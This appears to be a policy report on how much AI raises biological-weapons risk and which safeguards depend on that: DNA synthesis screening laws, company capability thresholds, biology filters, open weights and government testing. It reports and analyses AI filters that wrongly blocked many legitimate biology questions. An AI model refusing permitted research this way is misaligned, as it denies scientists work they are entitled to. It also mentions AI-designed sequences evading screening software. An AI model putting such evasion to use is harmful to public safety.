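Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories first cite the long-recognised danger that someone could misuse synthetic DNA, then say that AI outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. They call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" but the trend "hard to dispute", and see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode.

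The evidence supports this modest claim. AI models' test scores have risen quickly, but the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in the laboratory. Someone who doubts that better scores will lead to more laboratory success can still accept that they might.

The signatories add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the case for it decades ago. The conclusion still depends on the size of the total risk, as in the break-even test, and on whether screening works.

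Epstein and colleagues describe three schools of thought about that risk. People who consider it low see screening requirements as largely for show, since universities and funders already supervise the scientists who use synthetic DNA. People with a moderate view value screening mainly because it protects the DNA industry, partly by reducing companies' legal liability. People who fear a catastrophe want sophisticated screening everywhere. The last two groups can sign the same letter for different reasons, but the first group has no reason to join them, whatever its members think of AI.

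The signatories also describe screening as one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures, and note that many of the largest suppliers already do it. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite an estimate that screening in the UK brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. If the benefit is proportional to the risk, screening would still break even if the risk were only about 29 per cent (1 ÷ 3.5) of what the analysts assumed. That margin is small compared with the disagreement among experts. The middle half of estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spanned a factor of 200, so some panellists could reasonably think that screening costs more than it is worth.

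The letter's last argument is that if a dangerous order gets past the checks, investigators could use the supplier's records to trace it. The signatories believe that knowing this will deter people from misusing DNA, but they offer no evidence of how strong the deterrent would be. Deterrence is plausible for a scientist with a career to lose, but less so for someone who expects to die in the attack. Records are also of limited use if the company never established who the customer was.

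### Who signed, and why

Besides Amodei and Kapoor, the signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of technology companies. Jonas Sandbrink, who distinguished LLMs from biological design tools in 2023, also signed. Amodei, Kapoor and Harris do not appear to have published separate reasons for signing, so the letter is the best evidence of what they agree on.

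Other signatories differ in how much their reasons depend on AI. Christine Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who now runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wrote that AI lets more people learn laboratory lessons that once took researchers years, and that voluntary screening leaves dangerous gaps. James Diggans, a Twist Bioscience executive who chairs the board of the industry consortium, gave a reason that would apply just as well without LLMs. He told Wired, in remarks that Quartz reports, that anyone able to synthesise DNA should understand "what you're making and who you're making it for".

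Two more signatories, Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt, gave their views when the White House issued a screening policy in November. Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Wang (2026) quotes both in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the journal Science.

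Some signatories have little to lose by supporting screening. A rule that applies to DNA suppliers would cost AI companies almost nothing, and suppliers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do it too. The signatures of biologists such as David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, are more persuasive because laboratories like his would face any extra checks and delays.

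### Objections

Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports the objection that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective. Scientists have struggled with this for years, and a 2010 National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Definitions can also be too broad. A 2004 US law against making the smallpox virus arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine. In 2024 officials narrowed a draft screening rule from every sequence unique to regulated pathogens to only those genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

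When an order contains a sequence of concern, the DNA provider asks questions about the customer rather than automatically refusing the order. Listing a harmless sequence as a concern may delay a legitimate scientist, but leaving out a dangerous one is a more serious mistake, so the list can reasonably include some harmless sequences.

Small companies may find the cost harder to bear. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily but experts' salaries have not, so reviewing matches takes up a growing share of what a company earns. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large companies can comply more easily and could use the rules to entrench themselves. Franz and colleagues reply that a universal rule would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, and that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper.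 But companies that use the software still have to pay someone to investigate matches.

Mehta and Hopkins would prefer clear public standards and a larger market of specialist screening firms, so that small suppliers need not build their own systems. They also suggest tax incentives for those firms, nearly all of which are American. The incentives would help small suppliers but also strengthen an industry with an interest in keeping the rules strict. A public database of sequences of concern might avoid this problem. Respondents to a 2020 government request for comments said such a database would be one of the best ways to reduce costs, but others later warned that publishing it could help people who want to cause harm.

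An American law would also not apply to many foreign suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without announcing it, and the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest, so the share of orders that go unscreened may be much lower than the share of suppliers without identifiable screening. But suppliers that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery, which puts those that do at a disadvantage.

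Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to have influence abroad. Buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to screen to sell to them. They think the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But this would not halve the danger, because an attacker would not choose a supplier at random. Zakaria and colleagues therefore think it more urgent to get basic screening adopted everywhere than to perfect it in a few countries.

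*Benchtop synthesisers* are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The new White House policy requires these machines to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. According to Wang, Gronvall is concerned that this applies only to new machines, when many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but doesn't require it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on making benchtop synthesisers secure. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation whose co-founders signed the letter.

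Even companies that screen will miss some dangerous orders. In a 2024 test by Esvelt and two colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that the researchers thought should have been withheld. The industry consortium called the test misleading, saying that its members had screened the orders correctly and knew that the customers were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Given these two accounts, it is unclear how much the suppliers should have learned from checking the customer.

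AI may make dangerous sequences harder to detect. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed sequences could get past some screening software. After an update, the software caught 97 per cent of them, though performance still varied between tools in later tests. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less dependable than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Their goals for 2030 also allow for gaps. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

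Imperfect screening can still be worthwhile, but its benefit is easy to overstate. If half of the total risk involves ordered DNA and screening prevents half of those attacks, the total risk falls by a quarter. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help in any epidemic. Wormuth also regards screening as one layer of protection among several.

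### Does the urgency depend on AI?

The signatories want Congress to act "this session" because of "the pace at which the underlying technology is changing". DNA synthesis is changing too, but the letter presents the danger from DNA orders as old and the progress in AI as new. Someone who thinks AI makes no difference could accept the rest of the letter and still ask why a measure first proposed more than 20 years ago has become urgent.

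Such a person should still prefer an effective safeguard sooner, since each year of delay means another year of avoidable risk. The harm from waiting depends on how large that risk is. Suppose a compulsory rule would remove a third of the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the risk is 0.3 per cent, the experts' median estimate in the 2025 forecasting study, a year's delay adds 100 expected deaths. If it is 1.5 per cent, their estimate for a world with more capable AI, the delay adds 500.

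Mehta and Hopkins also warn that a mandate introduced before there are reliable ways to test screening software could become a paperwork exercise. They think the tests are now good enough, partly because of work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. People who support the same rule could still disagree about when to introduce it. Someone who thinks the tests are still inadequate and expects AI to improve slowly might sensibly wait another year for better ones, while someone who expects rapid progress would probably prefer to introduce an imperfect rule now and amend it later.

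The signatories are right that people with different views of AI can support screening, but those views affect how much good they should expect it to do. If AI gives more people the knowledge needed for an attack, access to materials becomes a more important barrier and screening prevents more attacks. If most people still fail in the laboratory, many of the attacks that screening blocks would have failed anyway. Screening would also be less useful if AI helped people design sequences that it misses.

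### The law at the end of 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy applies to organisations and researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

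The requirements take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. Anyone who breaks them can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to. The policy also depends on NIST, which must write the standards and test the software but is not guaranteed enough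 money to do it. A later president could revise the policy without asking Congress.

Two bills in Congress could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States to screen orders and customers. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. Both were still pending on 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them.

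The signatories also asked states to consider acting. A 2022 California law requires the state university system to write guidance on buying DNA from suppliers with safeguards. Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced a broader California bill, AB 1864, in February 2026, and New York legislators also have a bill. Mehta and Hopkins, whose account runs to mid-2026, list both as bills, not laws.

| Place | Measure | Who must screen | Status |
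|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Fully in force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All suppliers of DNA and benchtop synthesisers | Pending in the Senate |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All suppliers in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
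| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | DNA suppliers | Stalled as of mid-2026 |

The European proposal has the clearest penalties for suppliers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

### Twenty years of agreement

The federal advisory board proposed a funding requirement in December 2006, but one will not be fully in force until almost 21 years later. The last two American administrations both wanted one. The Biden administration wrote a version that was due to take effect in April 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it that May and ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the replacement came 15 months late. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, some scientists did not know which rules applied to them.

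Supporters of screening have often disagreed about who should require it and how. In 2021, a technology industry group objected to Maryland's screening bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules so that they wouldn't differ between states. The sponsors withdrew the bill, but Congress did not pass a national one. In New Zealand, the screening rules are part of a wider bill on gene technology, which stalled because politicians disagreed about genetically modified organisms.

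Congress has found it easier to support standards than a mandate. The House passed H.R. 3029 on 20 July 2026, less than seven weeks after the letter appeared, and the Senate referred it to a committee the next day. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would give NIST $5 million a year for five years to work on screening. The House Science Committee's summary in *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the bill strengthens biosecurity "without regulation".

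NTI now hopes for a mandatory screening law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

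## Which measures still depend on how large the uplift is?

Screening DNA orders can stop an attack whether or not AI helped plan it. A restriction on an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model would have made possible, so people who think AI adds little to the danger have little reason to accept the restriction's drawbacks.

The break-even test shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and that the yearly risk of one without AI is 0.05 per cent. One safeguard, perhaps better control of materials, halves the total risk, while another halves only the risk that AI adds. The table gives the yearly value of each safeguard in millions of dollars.

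| Effect of AI on the yearly risk | Halving the total risk | Halving the part AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 |
| 10 per cent higher | 275 | 25 |
| Twice as high | 500 | 250 |
| Five times as high | 1,250 | 1,000 |

If each safeguard costs $100 million a year, the one that acts on the total risk is worth the money in every row. The one that acts on AI is not worth it if AI raises the risk by 10 per cent, but is easily worth it if AI doubles the risk. Two experts who disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth can therefore both support controlling materials and still disagree about restricting models.

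### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

Several developers have adopted *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic had ruled out that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed the standard. Opus 4 did better on the tests, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons.

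The new safeguards included safety classifiers and payments to people who find ways around them. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. It aimed to block extended help with a whole weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up. It conceded that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and kept the option of removing them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

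OpenAI took a similar step that year. It had expected its next models to reach the "high" risk level in its own framework, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*. In July 2025 it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached that level in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies put the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe, the reverse of what Peppin and colleagues had asked for. That is reasonable if a missing safeguard would be much worse than a needless one, but poor tests, as well as dangerous models, can trigger such a rule. A sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would ever release a developer from it, since even the trial by Hong and colleagues could not have done so. The trial's results were compatible with LLMs more than doubling the completion rate.

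### The higher threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2.

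The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is mixed. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours for demanding scientific tasks, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the same estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. He also doubted that judging each modest improvement in this way would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

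Anthropic does not seem to apply the same burden of proof at CB-2 as it did to Opus 4. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic even thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can do that and still fall short of CB-2, which requires a model to replace scarce experts, not just help a capable team.

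An earlier version of the threshold focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies. Mythos 5 might have met that version. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, and there is a case for it, since almost any good scientific tool helps a team of experts to some extent. But the company changed the wording shortly before it had to make a close decision about the threshold.

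The main objection to company thresholds is conflict of interest. Anthropic defines the level, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and it would bear much of the burden of a stricter answer. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, gives an earlier example. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. The Belfer Center describes company frameworks as useful but inconsistent with one another and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

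Outsiders have made more specific criticisms of the tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, agrees that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2 but notes that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The post also estimates that, on one automated task, Anthropic gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. Its main concern is that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a similar version to test for other dangers.

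Self-assessment does not always favour the company, since Anthropic restricted Opus 4 when it could have claimed that the evidence was inconclusive. Mowshowitz and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusions as Anthropic, but they worked from results Anthropic chose to publish. An assessor who could see the unpublished results would be a better check. SecureBio has already played this role for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

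Whether a model crosses the lower threshold depends mainly on how much it helps novices in a laboratory. The higher threshold depends on how much it adds to a team that already includes trained scientists, and no published wet-lab trial appears to have measured that.

### Limits on answers

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone but has strong biology filters. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.

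When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its filters sent many biology questions to an older, weaker model. Although Mowshowitz worries a good deal about advanced AI, he called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic reduced the blocks by about 85 per cent two months after the release. Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so a vaccine researcher may gain less from the change than a cancer biologist.

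Because malicious users are rare, most of the people a filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose that 10 million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them intend harm. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the malicious users and 1 per cent of the others will block 95 people who intend harm and about 100,000 who do not. If each wrongly blocked person loses $200 worth of work, the filter costs $20 million. To be worth that, it must lower the chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by at least 0.002 percentage points.

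Cutting false alarms by 85 per cent without letting more malicious users through would reduce the cost to $3 million and the required benefit to 0.0003 percentage points. A more precise filter is therefore worth having even if AI adds much less to the risk. However, Anthropic's 85 per cent is a reduction in all blocks, and does not show how much protection the company gave up. The $200 also leaves out the largest possible loss, which is a treatment that arrives late or never because a scientist could not use the best model.

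### Verified access for researchers

Verification should let legitimate scientists avoid most of these burdens. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic argued that protecting sensitive biological content would require evidence about users' accounts and institutions, and some data retention. Fable 5 users already had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A large university can meet such conditions more easily than an independent researcher or a company with trade secrets.

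Verification can keep out a novice with no scientific affiliation, but it would do less to stop a qualified insider like the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. Those with access can also pass it on, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did. Someone who worries mainly about novices should therefore value verified access more than someone who worries mainly about trained scientists. The person worried about scientists would want the company to monitor what approved users do, which intrudes more on those users' privacy.

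### Releasing a model's weights

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters two months after releasing it, and could tighten them again, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense notes that people can run open models without any company overseeing them.

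The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute saw closed models as part of an effective defence. But open models let scientists work without sending confidential data to a company, and let outsiders study how a model behaves. They also give smaller laboratories and poorer countries tools that no foreign company can withdraw. American policy has so far favoured openness. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

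Whether to block the release of the next open-weight model depends on its estimated marginal risk. If that risk is zero, blocking the release would sacrifice the model's benefits without making anyone safer. If the model would be the first open one that could guide a novice through the laboratory work, a delay for further testing could be very valuable, because nobody could reverse the release. An American rule would also not cover foreign models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3.

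Open models also affect the value of restricting closed ones. Beam scored only five points below Claude Mythos Preview on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, although the test conditions differed. If an open model can answer the questions a closed model refuses nearly as well as the closed model could, the refusals mainly protect against people who don't know about the open model or can't run it.

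### Biological data and design tools

Limits on chatbots do not affect biological design tools. Two proposals from early 2026 would control these tools in different ways. In one, published in *Science*, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities proposed sorting biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels" and restricting the most sensitive data. Bettelheim and Owens report that the researchers were especially concerned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The researchers also complained that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

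NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers assess how risky each tool is and check users more carefully for the riskier ones. Running a tool on controlled servers costs more than posting it online, so NTI wants funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who follow the framework. Both groups would leave the vast majority of data and tools open and review the restrictions regularly.

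Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 report on safeguards, supports tiered access to data. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), she points out that much of the data held by drug companies is already restricted, so she worries more about open data and tools from universities. She acknowledges that limits could slow lifesaving research. Guerra contrasts biology with nuclear physics, where American policymakers treated information about weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Most biological research has never had a military purpose, so a similar presumption of secrecy would do much more harm.

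*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), published by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, raises an objection to managed access that applies equally to the later proposals. Developers need security experts to specify which threats to guard against, and until the experts do, nobody can tell which tools should be restricted or who should control them.

The uplift that design tools provide today is a weak argument for restricting data, and Guerra does not rely on it. She thinks AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. The Stanford team's viruses infect only bacteria, and making even those required elite scientists, a well-equipped laboratory and hundreds of designs. The case for acting now is that nobody can withdraw data once they are public. If the data are also expensive to produce, as Peppin and colleagues observed of biological data generally, an attacker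 could not easily replace them.

Support for these limits should therefore depend on whether agents will soon enable less skilled people to use design tools, and on how much worse the tools would perform without the restricted data. If a tool trained only on open data were almost as capable, the restriction would hinder legitimate researchers somewhat and achieve very little. Developers could safely test the difference in performance with viruses that infect bacteria.

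### Government testing before release

Government testing would answer the objection that companies judge their own models. Developers in the United States consult federal officials about risks voluntarily. The Belfer Center notes that there is no comprehensive federal system to review models before release, require outside audits or stop a dangerous release. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious body to do this.

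Raj Panjabi wants governments to set clear triggers for action before a crisis, and argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that a trigger may be hard to define because users still have to get materials and work within the limits of a laboratory, so dangerous ability will probably increase gradually and not cross a single clear line. SecureBio wants governments to build the capacity to assess models first, so that officials do not have to improvise when a worrying model is about to come out.

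Laboratory trials could detect a large uplift but not a small one. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 35 to 40 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, and about 320 in each group to detect a doubling. Trials can also take longer than the gap between model releases. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1. A government could run a large trial once or twice a year and use quicker tests to judge whether each new model differs much from the last one.

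Casado demands that governments first understand the marginal risks, and Peppin and colleagues warn against mandating unsound tests. Both arguments are more persuasive against a power to block releases than against a duty to submit models for testing. A duty to test is a relatively small burden and helps to measure the disputed uplift. A power to block releases could delay a model that millions of people would use for other purposes, so it is much harder to justify unless the uplift is large or the tests are good.

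Testing may have a further advantage in biology, because officials can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of past weapons programmes. Its value would still depend on what officials are willing to do with the results.

### Sorting the measures

RAND's August 2026 report recommends nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND considered only disasters at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters have mostly considered epidemics of 100,000 deaths, which are far smaller, so their estimates cannot simply be used to judge RAND's proposals.

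The RAND analysts divided potential attackers into six profiles, from a lone person or small group with few resources to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Controls on information and materials may stop the lone attacker. They would do little to stop a state, but a state has more to lose, so it is easier to deter. Groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

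The next table uses RAND's four aims to sort examples of the main measures by how much the case for each depends on a high estimate of uplift. The sorting is this report's analysis, not RAND's.

| Measure | RAND's aim | Dependence on high uplift | Estimate that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection of outbreaks and rapid response | Deter | Low | Cost of natural and deliberate epidemics |
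| Synthesis screening | Disrupt | Low | Total risk, and how many attackers would order DNA |
| Sharing warning signs between AI companies, DNA suppliers and agencies | Detect | Medium | How often attackers leave traces in more than one place |
| Government testing without a veto | Detect | Medium | Chance that the results would change a decision |
| Tiered access to data and design tools | Manage access | High, but for future tools | How much restricted data improve the tools |
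| Limits on chatbots' answers | Manage access | High | Help for malicious users beyond what open models give |
| Blocking the release of open-weight models or other new models | Manage access | Very high | What the next model adds to those already available |

Early detection comes first because it would be useful against natural epidemics even if nobody attempted an attack. Guerra also expects it to deter attackers, who may give up if they believe governments will contain an outbreak and trace it to them. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues also make resilience central to their strategy in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). Deterrence is the least certain of the benefits, but early detection would be worthwhile without it.

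The value of sharing warning signs depends partly on how large the uplift is, because some of the signs come from AI companies' records. An unusual DNA order and a worrying conversation with a chatbot may each look harmless until someone sees both. If attackers don't use chatbots, the system loses one source of warnings but can still combine the others. It would also require companies to pass on information about customers who have probably done nothing wrong, which is a drawback even if the system is cheap to run.

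The ranking could change with the design of a measure. A filter that blocks a handful of very specific requests has so few drawbacks that a small uplift would justify it, whereas only a high estimate of the total risk would justify a screening law that delayed every order by a month. People who disagree about uplift might therefore agree on a narrow version of a measure even if they disagree about a broad one.

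The time needed to put a measure in place matters too. The RAND analysts expect the hardest of their nine measures to take more than four years to build, while Anthropic changed its biology filters in two months. A government can reasonably wait for better evidence before requiring a restriction that companies could impose quickly. But if it waits for proof of large uplift before starting on a four-year measure, it will lack that measure for four years after the proof arrives, when it may need the measure most.
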